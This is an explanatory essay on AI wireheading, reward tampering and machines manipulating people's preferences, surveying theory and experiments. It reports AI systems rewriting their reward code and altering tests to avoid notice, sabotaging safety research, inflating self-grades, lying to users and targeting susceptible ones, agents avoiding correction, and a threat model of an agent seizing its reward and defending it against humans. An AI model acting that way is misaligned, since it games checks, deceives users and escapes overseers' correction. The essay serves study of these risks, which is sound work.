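*Value learners & wireheading* points out that the weighted sum depends only on the history, so it is just another utility function over histories. The designers still have to get that function right for every history the machine might bring about. The same post warns that an agent with a starting utility function and rules for updating it can develop in surprising directions, some of them much like wireheading. Simple methods of learning goals from human behaviour have a related weakness, because a machine might alter its own inputs until the evidence favoured a goal that was easy to satisfy.

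After the dispute over smiley faces, Hibbard described a different approach in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). The agent learns a model of the world from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from the model. Hibbard compares this to his concern for his dogs, which he cannot see but believes are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. Because he cares about the dogs and not about his own impressions, he has a reason to avoid any delusion that would stop him from knowing how they are.

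He works through an example with three variables, s, r and v, each either 0 or 1. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The new s is 1 if the previous r and v differed and 0 if they matched, except that 1% of the time this is reversed. The agent can see s and v but earns utility for guessing r. It can also replace its readings of s and v with any values it likes.

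As long as the agent watches the real values, it can always work out r, because r is the last value of s. If it replaces its readings, it can no longer see when the 1% exceptions happen. After 70 steps without real readings, its guesses would be right only about 72% of the time, and eventually they would be no better than a coin toss. Falsifying its inputs would lower its expected utility, so it leaves them alone.

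This is an example, not a proof about agents in general. In a world without randomness, an agent with a perfect model would no longer need accurate readings. The designers also have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. They might write "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", and the agent would then have to find something in its model that matches. It might find nothing or the wrong thing, which brings back the dispute about where to draw the line around human happiness. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard answers the related objection that his design needs an accurate model. He says that agents with inaccurate models will fail in much simpler ways, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

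Armstrong raised another doubt in *Superintelligence and wireheading*. Suppose a machine has one module that suggests plans, another that rates them and a third that picks the plan with the highest rating. If the third module alone became extremely capable, it might start to pick actions that raise future ratings, or even rewire the module that rates plans. Part of the machine would then wirehead even if the machine's utility function were about the real world. A commenter asked why anyone would train the third module to raise future ratings when its job is to make the current choice well. This objection seems sound for modules that people write by hand, but if training produces the module, its designers may not know exactly what it optimises for.

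### Reward tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) sets out which designs remove the incentive to tamper, and under what assumptions. It uses diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have an incentive to influence something for the sake of reward only if a path of arrows runs from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward. Such a path does not guarantee an incentive, so the diagrams can only rule incentives out.

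The paper separates tampering with the reward function, the program that computes the reward, from tampering with the information that this program receives. Its example of the first kind is a small grid on which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The agent's reward is

w₁ × (diamonds in the goal area) + w₂ × (rocks in the goal area),

where each weight is either +1 or −1. The designers want diamonds, but at the start the function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the weights. The agent can also walk round the user, or stand on special squares that let it switch the weights itself. What it does depends on how it judges its plans.

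| How the agent judges a plan | What it does |
|---|---|
| By the reward it will actually receive | Sets both weights to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| By its current reward function, taking into account that a later change would alter its behaviour | Avoids the user, keeps the mistaken function and collects rocks |
| By its current reward function, as if its behaviour would never change | Neither avoids the user nor switches the weights, and ends up collecting diamonds |
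| By its best estimate of the function the user intends | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
| By the function the user would have set if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds |

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed having an agent judge the future by its current reward function, which removes its motive for turning the reward up. However, an agent that foresees changes to that function has a motive to prevent them, even if they are corrections. An agent that ignores such changes has no reason to resist or cause them, but it cannot prepare for a correction it should expect.

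Agents that estimate the intended function can prepare, but they may seek information too aggressively. Everitt and colleagues mention that such an agent might forcefully interrogate the user. Because it never observes the intended reward, it also has to interpret what the user tells it using its designers' assumptions, which it cannot check. If those assumptions are wrong, it may treat a genuine correction as uninformative. The agent in the last row avoids this problem, but may ignore a correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy.

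The guarantees also assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions and that rewards depend only on the state of the world. Some also require that the function reveals nothing about how the world works. These assumptions can fail in ordinary ways, such as when an agent changes its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate.

In the second kind of tampering, the agent on the grid covers parts of its camera lens with pictures of diamonds. Everitt and colleagues adopt a version of Hibbard's answer and base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that remembers sticking a picture on the lens won't believe it is looking at a diamond. But the reward function has to interpret those beliefs correctly, or the agent can exploit any errors. The agent's observations must also sometimes show whether it has done the task, or its beliefs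 might not contain this information.

A reward function could in principle take every action and observation so far as input and give reward only if the agent had followed the right policy. Such a function would have little practical use, because anyone who could write it could usually program the policy directly.

Everitt and colleagues try to remove the agent's motive for tampering with its reward. They don't expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to prevent tampering indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. Several of their designs can work together, but all of them leave open how to specify a good reward function.

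### Would a wireheaded machine be harmless?

Wireheading may not solve the problem of dangerous machines by itself. Yampolskiy describes the view that it would, because any system able to understand and change itself would give itself reward and stop doing anything useful. On this view, the system would be a bad investment but not much of a threat.

The rats make this view seem more plausible than it is. A rat that presses a lever all day neglects its own survival, but a machine that maximises future reward has a strong reason to survive. Ring and Orseau note that a reinforcement learner needs to falsify only its reward, so it can still reason and receive other information about the world. They then suppose that the world can alter the agent's code. In a simplified case, the only alternative to the original agent is a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and gets no reward. The original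 agent can get a reward of 1 from the delusion box at every step, as long as it exists. Maximising reward is then the same as preserving its own code, so the best reinforcement learner behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive.

A machine that seeks only a limited amount of reward may still neglect its work if it can tamper with that reward. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested agents with bounded homeostatic rewards, which encourage an agent to keep some quantity near a set level, as thirst does in animals. All 80 agents, 20 in each of four settings, tampered. When tampering was possible, only 1 of 20 agents solved the task in one setting, and none did in another. In both settings, all 20 comparison agents solved it when tampering was impossible. In a separate, simpler test, the best possible behaviour was to tamper once or twice and still reach the goal within 13 steps.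 Satisfying the agents therefore need not have stopped them working, but they mostly learned to tamper. Small agents like these could not endanger anyone, so the experiment is better evidence about usefulness than about danger.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, give the fullest argument that a machine taking control of its own reward is dangerous, based on six premises. They imagine a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to an agent as its reward. The agent's experience fits equally well with its reward depending on the number on the box or on the number the camera sees.

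1. A sufficiently advanced agent will form hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as people do. Its environment includes the process that produces its reward, so it will consider both explanations.
2. It will probably understand the costs and benefits of learning more, and act on them. It could test the two explanations by putting a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera.
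3. It probably has no strong built-in bias against the explanation that involves the camera.
4. The test costs little, whichever explanation is true.
5. If no theoretical argument could rule out some achievement, it is probably possible for an agent with a rich enough range of actions. Taking lasting control of the reward is such an achievement.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat less capable opponents in any contest that it is possible to win. This includes people who want their camera back.

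Under the first four premises, the agent seeks control of the signal, and the last two give reason to think it would succeed. The agent can't rule out the explanation involving the camera by observation. If it tries the paper, it receives a reward of 1, as that explanation predicts, and until it tries, both explanations fit what it has seen.

After taking control of the camera, the agent still has reason to guard against interference. Suppose it expects to receive rewards for another million steps and has a 99.9% chance of keeping control throughout. If losing control would mean losing all of that reward, raising the chance to 99.99% adds the equivalent of 900 steps of full reward in expectation. Spare cameras, stronger defences and reserves of energy could all help, and the agent gains nothing by leaving resources for people who need them to grow food. In their popular account for The Decoder,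 Cohen and Hutter wrote that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

The conclusion depends on the premises and on the agent having a long horizon. An agent that cares only about its reward over the next few minutes has little reason to build defences. Cohen and colleagues discuss short horizons, imitation of humans and quantilisation as ways to avoid the problem, and raise concerns about each. The fifth premise fails for systems that can take only a few kinds of action, as Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* notes, though internet access would allow many more. The sixth is hardest to judge, because it depends on how far ahead the machine is and whether other capable machines would side with people.

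### Whether trained machines pursue reward

Everything so far concerns agents that choose their actions to get reward. Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reinforcement learning does not normally produce such agents. During training, reward changes the network's parameters and so strengthens whatever computations led to it. This process doesn't require the network to represent reward, let alone pursue it. A robot that receives reward for putting rubbish in a bin may come to care about rubbish and bins rather than reward.

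On this account, a machine that has never tampered with its reward during training has never been reinforced for doing so. It might understand that it could seize the reward button and still have no desire to. It might even avoid the button, because the reward would retrain it to care about buttons instead of bins. Similarly, people can know that a drug would give them intense pleasure and refuse it because they don't want to become addicts.

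Defenders of the argument about the camera reply that it concerns how an agent behaves, not what it values for its own sake. A policy that does extremely well by the standard of reinforcement learning will take control of its reward if it knows how to and can get away with it, because otherwise it would give up reward it could have had. Also, the first premise is that an advanced agent *will* model where its reward comes from, not merely that it could.

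Turner can accept that the highest-scoring policy would tamper with its reward and still deny that training is likely to find that policy. Whether training finds it probably depends on what the machine encounters there. A robot trained only to bin rubbish has little reason to consider how it is scored. For a language model trained on thousands of unrelated tasks, many with imperfect automatic tests, working out what the tests check may be one of the few skills that help with nearly every task.

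### Experiments on language models

Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic gave an early demonstration of a model tampering with its own reward in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained a language model on a series of tasks with exploitable flaws. In the first, the model could earn reward by agreeing with a user's politics, and in a later one by altering a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. They then gave the model access to the code that computed its reward, a situation it had not met in training. It rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, about 0.14%, and in 7 of these it also altered tests to avoid being noticed. A model without this training never rewrote its reward in 100,000 trials. The researchers had designed the series to encourage this progression, but they had never rewarded the model for rewriting its reward.

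*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) examines a more direct form of control, in which a model grades its own work. It derives conditions under which controlling the reward always yields more reward than doing the task, then tests two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. When the models' grades determined their reward, they inflated the grades without becoming more accurate, especially on tasks with no clear right answer, such as summarising. They did not inflate the grades when these had no effect on the reward. Separating the grade from the reward is therefore a simple precaution, though the reward must then come from another source.

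In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which used coding tasks from the company's real training. The researchers gave a model information about possible hacks, then trained it on tasks they knew to be vulnerable. One hack made a test program exit early with a code that signals success, so the tests appeared to pass. This is close to wireheading as *Defining AI wireheading* defines it, since the model interferes with a narrow channel that should measure whether its code works.

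Once the model had learned to hack, it also behaved worse in situations that had nothing to do with passing tests. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of trials. When they told it during training that hacking was acceptable, it still hacked, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. A simple desire for reward would not explain the drop, because the hacks earned the same reward either way. The result fits Turner's view that reward strengthens broader patterns of thought.

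More capable agents have since shown an interest in how people score them. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on an incident in which agents in a security evaluation had attacked an outside company's systems. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The first two premises about the camera predict this kind of curiosity. The incident is weaker evidence for the later steps, because an agent that wants to know how to pass one test may not want to control its score for ever.

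## Changing people so that they are satisfied

A machine whose goal is to satisfy people can raise their satisfaction by changing them, because satisfaction depends on what people want, believe and feel as well as on what they get. Hibbard gave up his smile proposal for this reason. The machine can change people in this way without tampering with a sensor or a score, and without misunderstanding anyone. Its measurements of their satisfaction can be accurate, and afterwards the people might truthfully say that they were content.

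### Four ways to do it

The most direct way is to wirehead humans, which means stimulating their brains so that they feel pleasure whatever is happening in their lives. In *Friendly superintelligent AI*, Prinzing imagines a machine that has correctly learned the concept of human happiness and aims to maximise it. It might still implant electrodes in everyone and induce "a perpetual state of vacuous, drooling euphoria". Crude versions of this already exist. The psychiatrist Robert Heath, who began putting electrodes in patients' brains in the 1950s, let some of them press a button to deliver the current. One patient pressed it about 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when the researchers took the device away. Heath said that people did not stimulate themselves constantly as long as they felt well, and that the current had a big effect only when they were depressed. A superintelligence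 could presumably do better. If it cared only about the amount of pleasure, it might replace people with hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible.

A machine can also tell comforting lies. In an example of Yudkowsky's, a parent's daughter leaves for a distant supercluster and her ship is lost on the way. The parent stays happy as long as the machine hides the news. This lie is easy to maintain because the parent never expected to hear from her again. Most lies would be harder to maintain. If the daughter had promised to write every month, the machine would have to forge her letters and keep the parent away from anyone who knew the truth. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay couldn't feel sad about not knowing of a disaster he couldn't prevent. But the parent might want to mourn the daughter, or might be saving money for a second ship.

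Preference shifting raises people's satisfaction by changing what they want instead of giving them what they wanted. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant learned in training to maximise her future satisfaction, so it soothes her worries about her health, which satisfies her more than constant encouragement to eat vegetables would. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt. She is truly satisfied, but she would have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request.

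The last way is to confine people to safe, dull lives. In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots arrive with a directive to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They take over all the work, then forbid anything that might cause an injury, including most of what people enjoy. They operate on the brains of those who remain unhappy. At the end, the main character is afraid of the operation, so he assures a robot that he is perfectly happy. The robots' goal is to protect people rather than please them, but it gives them the same reason to remove discontent.

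### Why people's objections may not protect them

Even if people would hate all this, their objections are a weak defence against a machine designed to satisfy them, because it can treat an objection as one more source of dissatisfaction to remove. The parent never finds out and so never objects, and Heath's patient protested only about losing the current.

Suppose a machine has $1 million to spend and its score is the number of satisfied people in a town. A hundred residents each want a house by the sea, and nothing else bothers them. A house costs $100,000, so the machine can satisfy ten of them by building houses. It could instead spend $1,000 per person on a year of carefully chosen conversations, after which each of them would prefer their present flat. That would satisfy all hundred for $100,000.

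Suppose the residents resent being manipulated, and that this resentment counts as dissatisfaction. If the machine can talk them out of it for another $2,000 each, it satisfies everyone for $300,000. Houses become cheaper only if removing the resentment costs more than $99,000 per person. Hiding the manipulation might cost even less than persuading people to accept it.

The objection would be stronger if the score depended on what people wanted before the machine influenced them. The conversations would then not raise the score, because the residents originally wanted houses. But people also change their minds for good reasons, and a machine that followed their original wishes would have to ignore those changes.

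### Which preferences should count

Carroll and colleagues examine this choice mathematically. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, has states s, actions a, the probability of each next state s′, and a reward function R(s, a, s′). Carroll and colleagues add a set of cognitive states, Θ. Each cognitive state θ includes everything that affects how the person judges events, such as their beliefs and emotions, and has its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′). The machine's actions can change both the world and the person, with probabilities T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a). The same event can therefore be good according to one version of the person and bad according to another. They call the problem normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best according to every version the person could become.

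In the paper's main example, a machine can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob values being influenced at −100. Once influenced, he values further influence at +100 per step. If the machine adds up his evaluations as he makes them, influencing him for three steps yields −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. When the machine plans over three or more steps, its best plan is to influence him at every step, although he did not want this at the start.

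They compare eight definitions of what an aligned machine should maximise.

| Definition | Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | It can pay to make the person easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so influencing Bob pays even in a single step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | It can lock in early preferences, and may still change the person |
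| Natural shifts reward | The person as they might have become without the machine | The machine cannot help them develop beyond that, and may still change them |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the machine must leave the development of their preferences unchanged | The machine can often do little or nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring all later steps | Some influence pays immediately, and the machine is less capable |
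| Privileged reward | One version of the person that the designers consider correct | The designers must choose that version, and pursuing its wishes may still change the person |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Doing nothing may be the only option that passes |

A machine that optimises initial reward can have a reason to influence people's later preferences, even though it ignores those preferences and so seems the safest of these. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek has a great ambition to become a poet, but does nothing about it. If his assistant motivates him to become one, he will hate the life, and his new self will value each step of it at −10. A machine that follows his initial wishes pushes him into poetry and keeps him there permanently. Similarly, if someone starts therapy with a chatbot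 while they still endorse unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage those patterns if it follows their initial preferences.

Shortening the machine's planning horizon helps with only some kinds of influence. A machine cannot learn a ten-step manipulation if it plans only five steps ahead, and a short horizon may end before a manipulation gains more reward than it gives up. Carroll and colleagues prove a converse for a simple class of problems with two reward functions and an irreversible change. If the average reward per step can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a machine that maximises real-time reward over a long enough horizon will make the change. However, a machine that looks one step ahead may still serve clickbait, which users like for a moment but which later erodes their trust. With a longer horizon, the machine would take that loss of trust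 into account.

ParetoUD, the paper's own proposal, requires a machine's policy π to be at least as good as inaction as judged by every version of the person: EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for all θ in Θ. EU_θ is the expected total reward according to R_θ, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. From the policies that meet this requirement, the machine picks one such that no other is better for one version without being worse for another. In Bob's case, only inaction meets the requirement, because one version of him wants conspiracy theories and the other does not.

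These proofs show that each definition can fail in very small example worlds. They don't show how often each would fail in practice, and Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved the problem. The proofs also assume that the designers know all the reward functions and how they change. This makes the result more worrying, because the difficulty remains even with that knowledge.

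### Futures chosen for how good they look

Designers might instead let people inspect a future before the machine brings it about. Armstrong argued against relying on this in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*. He imagines an evil superintelligence that can only design future worlds and show them to people, with an honest plan for creating each one. If people approve a world, its plan goes ahead. The machine would design a siren world, which looks irresistible but hides terrible suffering at a level of detail that no inspector could reach.

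Armstrong describes a siren world that he thinks might fool him. At first it looks complicated and rather frightening, with a hint of something deeper. The longer he studies it, the better he seems to understand his own values, and he comes to see every doubt as confirmation that the designer understands him. By the time he approves the world, his standards may have changed. Asking a person's permission in advance therefore doesn't guarantee that their decision will reflect their original preferences.

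If siren worlds are possible, an unlimited search for the world that best passes inspection might find one even without an evil machine to design it. Armstrong thinks the search would more often find "marketing worlds", which hide no deliberate evil but are optimised to seem good. He imagines two superintelligences competing to show an observer the happiest population. One looks after independent people who really are happy, and the other controls convincing puppets. The puppets would probably win, because happy people don't spend all their time demonstrating their happiness. Adding more checks changes what a world must pass to win, but the search still favours passing the checks over being good.

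Armstrong's remedy is to search less hard, for example by picking at random among worlds that seem acceptable, or by taking the first one found. Suppose that one world in a thousand is acceptable, one in a trillion is a siren or marketing world, and all of these pass inspection. A world picked at random from those that pass then has a one-in-a-billion chance of being deceptive. A search through ten trillion worlds for the one that looks best has a more than 99.99% chance of including a deceptive world, and would probably select it. Armstrong also suggests limiting the search to 25 yes-or-no decisions about the real future, which gives about 33 million worlds. At the same rates, about 33,000 of these would be acceptable, and there is only about a 0.003% chance that any would be deceptive. These rates are invented, and the remedy fails if one of the decisions is whether to switch on a machine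 that itself optimises for passing inspection.

A commenter asked how anyone could search through whole universes, and thought a dangerous machine was more likely to market itself as safe. Armstrong answered that people may well ask an AI to simulate the results of its plan and then approve or reject what they see. This version of his worry seems more practical, and it requires only one persuasive presentation.

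### Whether anything is lost

Another of Yudkowsky's readers asked why people should not accept a future of permanent, maximum happiness. Hedonists, who hold that only pleasure and the absence of suffering make a life good for the person living it, have some reason to accept such a future.

The usual argument against the view that only experiences matter comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagined an experience machine that could make someone feel they were writing a great novel or making a friend while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain. They could choose the next two years of experiences in advance, and once inside they would not know they were in the tank. If only experiences mattered, they would seem to have no reason to refuse. Nozick expected people to refuse because they want to do things rather than just feel as if they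 were doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to be in contact with a reality that people did not make.

A hedonist can accept that people refuse to enter the experience machine, but deny that this shows what is good for them. People may refuse because they fear the machine will break, find electrodes disgusting, or prefer the life they already have. Felipe De Brigard tested the last possibility in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). He asked students to imagine learning that they were already in an experience machine by mistake, and that they could leave. When their real life was that of a prisoner in a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay. When he told them nothing about their real life, 46% chose to stay, and when their real life was that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50% did. De Brigard took this as evidence that people favour the status quo,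 whether or not it is real.

Later surveys also found that people's answers depend heavily on how the choice is described. In *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), Dan Weijers reported that 84% refused the machine in a version close to the original. He then asked people to choose for a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, which removes most of the preference for the familiar, and they split roughly evenly. In *Nozick's Experience Machine* (2018), Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 29% would accept the machine but 53% would accept a pill that gave them similar experiences.

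These results weaken the argument from refusal quite a lot, but they don't establish hedonism. About half the students would have given up the only life they knew for a real one that De Brigard had not described, and 13% chose prison. Some of those who stayed may have done so for their friends and family in the machine, not just for pleasure. The surveys also record what people say they would choose, and people can be wrong about what would be good for them.

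How much is lost also depends on the method. A hedonist has little reason to object to electrodes that work, or to the lie to the parent if nobody suffers from it later. On the view that a good life consists in getting what one wants, the lie is a loss, because the parent wanted the daughter to be alive and she is not. Defenders of that view have more trouble condemning preference shifting, because the altered person gets what they now want. They have to explain why the original wish should still count. Williamson's humans seem badly off on either view until the robots operate on them.

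Prinzing hopes to avoid the choice by giving the machine the final goal of loving people, which means caring about their well-being for its own sake. Such a machine would not satisfy every desire. It might refuse someone a house by the sea if having one would be bad for her, much as a loving father sometimes lets his daughter struggle. Prinzing adds that autonomy is part of well-being, so the machine would be reluctant to impose its own idea of a good life. He admits that it would need sensible views about well-being, because a religious zealot may sincerely believe that forcible conversion is good for the convert. He expects a superintelligence to be better informed about well-being than people are. But if it became convinced of hedonism, it might put everyone in the tank because it loved them and believed this was best for them.

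### When a change of preference is legitimate

Some influences on what people want are welcome. A good teacher can lead a pupil to love a subject they once found tedious, and people often go to therapy because they want to stop wanting something. Carroll and colleagues point out that influence may be the main reason to have an AI tutor or therapist.

They also warn that the mathematics alone may not be enough to tell good influence from bad. If the story about Bob changes but the numbers stay the same, the influence can even seem desirable. For instance, the first step might be a piano lesson that a child dreads, and the later steps might be lessons that the child has come to love. The child's later approval is some evidence in favour of the lessons, but Bob also approves later, so approval that a machine can produce does not by itself justify what the machine did.

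How a person came to change therefore matters. A change is more acceptable if the person asked for it, understood what was likely to happen, could stop at any point, and changed through reasons and experiences they could examine for themselves. What Alice's assistant did fails the first condition, because she had asked for the opposite. Therapy usually meets the conditions, although a patient may not be able to foresee how it will change them. Even so, a very capable machine might satisfy most of them and still select, from thousands of true facts and honest arguments, the ones that would lead the person to the result it was optimising for.

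*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) offers a related standard for conversations with AI, under which an interaction disempowers someone if it makes their beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less true to their own values, or their actions less in line with those values. Deferring to someone else is not in itself a problem. A patient may rely on a doctor who controls both the prescriptions and most of what the patient knows about the illness, and whether this does harm depends on whether the doctor serves the patient's interests as the patient sees them. The standard is useful for judging a conversation, but it assumes that people have deeper values that stay steady enough to judge by, and a long campaign of preference shifting might change those too.

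### Evidence from language models

In an early experiment, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to please its users. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. Within a few rounds, the model agreed with extreme political opinions and encouraged users to take drugs if they rated such encouragement highly.

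The model also learned to single out susceptible users. In the therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of users likely to reward harmful encouragement. The model identified these users from how the conversation described their character, and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

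Two of the tasks come close to preference shifting. In one, users wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed, and they gave poor ratings if the model admitted this. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When another AI filtered the worst conversations out of the training data, the model stopped lying but learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In the other task, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking, and later gave better ratings if they had done it and enjoyed it. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks so that more users would go ahead.

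This is good evidence that user ratings can reward manipulation, but the experiment does not resemble the feared outcome, in which a machine works on a person for years. The users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues call the setup of the smoking task unrealistic. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Training on conversations of up to ten exchanges was too unstable to produce noticeably more harm.

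Real users experienced a milder version of this in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy in check. It had first explained that it "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

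The release decision resembles Armstrong's inspection on a small scale. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and users in a small trial liked it. OpenAI completed the rollout on 25 April and began to withdraw the update three days later. The incident shows that a company can train and release a model that pleases people in ways it never intended, even with several checks. It falls well short of the feared outcome because the flattery was obvious and OpenAI could restore the earlier version. There is also no sign that the model was trying to change anyone's preferences.

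Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations with the company's own chatbot from one week in December 2025. They found that 0.076% of the conversations had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for instance because the chatbot agreed that the user was the victim of an organised plot. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these daily. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with fewer than 1% of those about software development.

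Actual harm is harder to detect. The classifiers found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief and acted on it in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018%. In the second group, people had sent messages that the chatbot had drafted, often to a partner or relative, and later wrote things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, since many people never come back to say what happened. The classifiers can also misclassify a conversation, although more than 95% of their ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

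The chatbot rarely invented falsehoods. More often, users sought confirmation, got it, and built on it. In separate data from users who rated their conversations, conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more thumbs-up ratings than average. A developer who trained on these ratings alone would risk rewarding such conversations. They also became more common in the rated data between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, but the mix of people giving ratings may have changed.

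All this is much less extreme than a machine remaking people to suit its goal. The chatbot mostly went along with what users already wanted, the great majority of conversations showed no serious problem, and people could close the window and ask someone else. The cases in which users had acted on distorted beliefs are more troubling. Most of these users still held those beliefs and expressed no regret, so they would probably give the chatbot good ratings.

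## Replacing people with cheaper things that fit the definition

A machine that drugs people or changes what they want still has to keep them alive, which takes food, housing and energy. Suppose its goal is to have as many happy beings as possible, and something that needs far fewer resources than a person meets its definition of a happy being. The machine can then better achieve its goal by using the resources that people live on to make those things instead.

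### The Super Happy Agent

In 2008, Yudkowsky used the name Super Happy Agent for a tiny program that has an enormous number in its reward centre but no friends, no memories and nothing to be happy about. A similar agent in *Magical Categories* also lacks these and has a happiness counter set to a googolplex, which is a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros.

Suppose that keeping one person happy takes 10 kilowatts, counting farms, homes and transport, and that the same power could run a billion copies of the program. If the machine counts each copy as a happy being, it can use that power to support a billion happy beings instead of one. Some doubt about whether the copies count would not protect people. A machine that maximised the expected number of happy beings, and gave the copies a one in a thousand chance of counting, would still value them a million times as highly as the person. These figures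 are invented, but the program is so much simpler than a person that the real ratio would probably be enormous. If the definition also measured each being's happiness by the number in its reward centre, the machine could double the largest possible number by adding one bit of memory.

Few people would call the program happy. One participant in an online discussion about the welfare of reinforcement learners suggested that, if such programs might feel anything, adding a huge number to every reward could do good with very little effort. But adding the same amount to every reward often doesn't change an agent's best behaviour, so it is hard to see why the agent would be happier.

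A better definition of happiness excludes this program but may include another. Daswani and Leike (2015) define a reinforcement learner's happiness as its temporal difference error, the difference between how well things have turned out and how well it expected them to. This is r + γV′ − V, where r is the latest reward, V is the total future reward the agent expected beforehand, V′ is the total it expects now, and γ is a discount for delay. With a reward of 1 at every step and γ = 0.9, an agent that has learned what to expect has V = V′ = 10. Its happiness is 1 + 9 − 10 = 0, and it would still be 0 with a bigger reward once the agent came to expect it.

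However, someone could write a program that never learns and fix its expectation at −1,000,000. Its happiness would be 1 − 900,000 + 1,000,000 = 100,001 at every step. Daswani and Leike note that their definition meets most of the conditions they set for it and agrees with research on people. They did not propose it as a goal for a powerful machine. A definition can describe ordinary learners well and still give absurd results for a program built to exploit it.

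### How a learned concept could include it

Yudkowsky argues that designers could include such a program in a machine's goal by accident. They would teach the machine about happiness through examples, none of which would be a Super Happy Agent, so whether it counts such an agent as happy depends on how it generalises. If the machine then searches for whatever fits its concept of happiness and takes the fewest resources to make, it will tend to find things the concept includes by mistake.

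*Magical Categories* uses counting to support the middle of this argument. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept such as "smile" divides these images into those that fit it and those that don't, and there are 2^(2^65,536) ways to do that. With only two pixels, there are four possible images and sixteen possible concepts. If a teacher labels three of the images, two concepts still fit the labels, and one includes the fourth image while the other excludes it. Examples alone never determine how to classify a new image, so the machine needs an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some generalisations over others.

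Testing helps only if the tests resemble what the machine will encounter later. In the story about the tanks, the researchers held back 100 photographs to test the network. It passed because these were taken on the same cloudy and sunny days as the rest, but it then did no better than chance on the Pentagon's own photographs.

Some new cases also raise moral questions that the old ones did not. The family of Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage, fought in court over whether to keep her alive with a feeding tube. Yudkowsky points out that a machine could not learn whether withdrawing her life support was murder from pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece. Nobody was on life support then, so the considerations that matter in her case would not affect how anyone labelled the pictures. People settle such cases by thinking about what they value, and the machine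 may not share those values. Yudkowsky thinks people overlook the difficulty because they make these judgements without noticing. A molecular smiley face seems so obviously wrong to them that they expect any intelligent mind to reject it.

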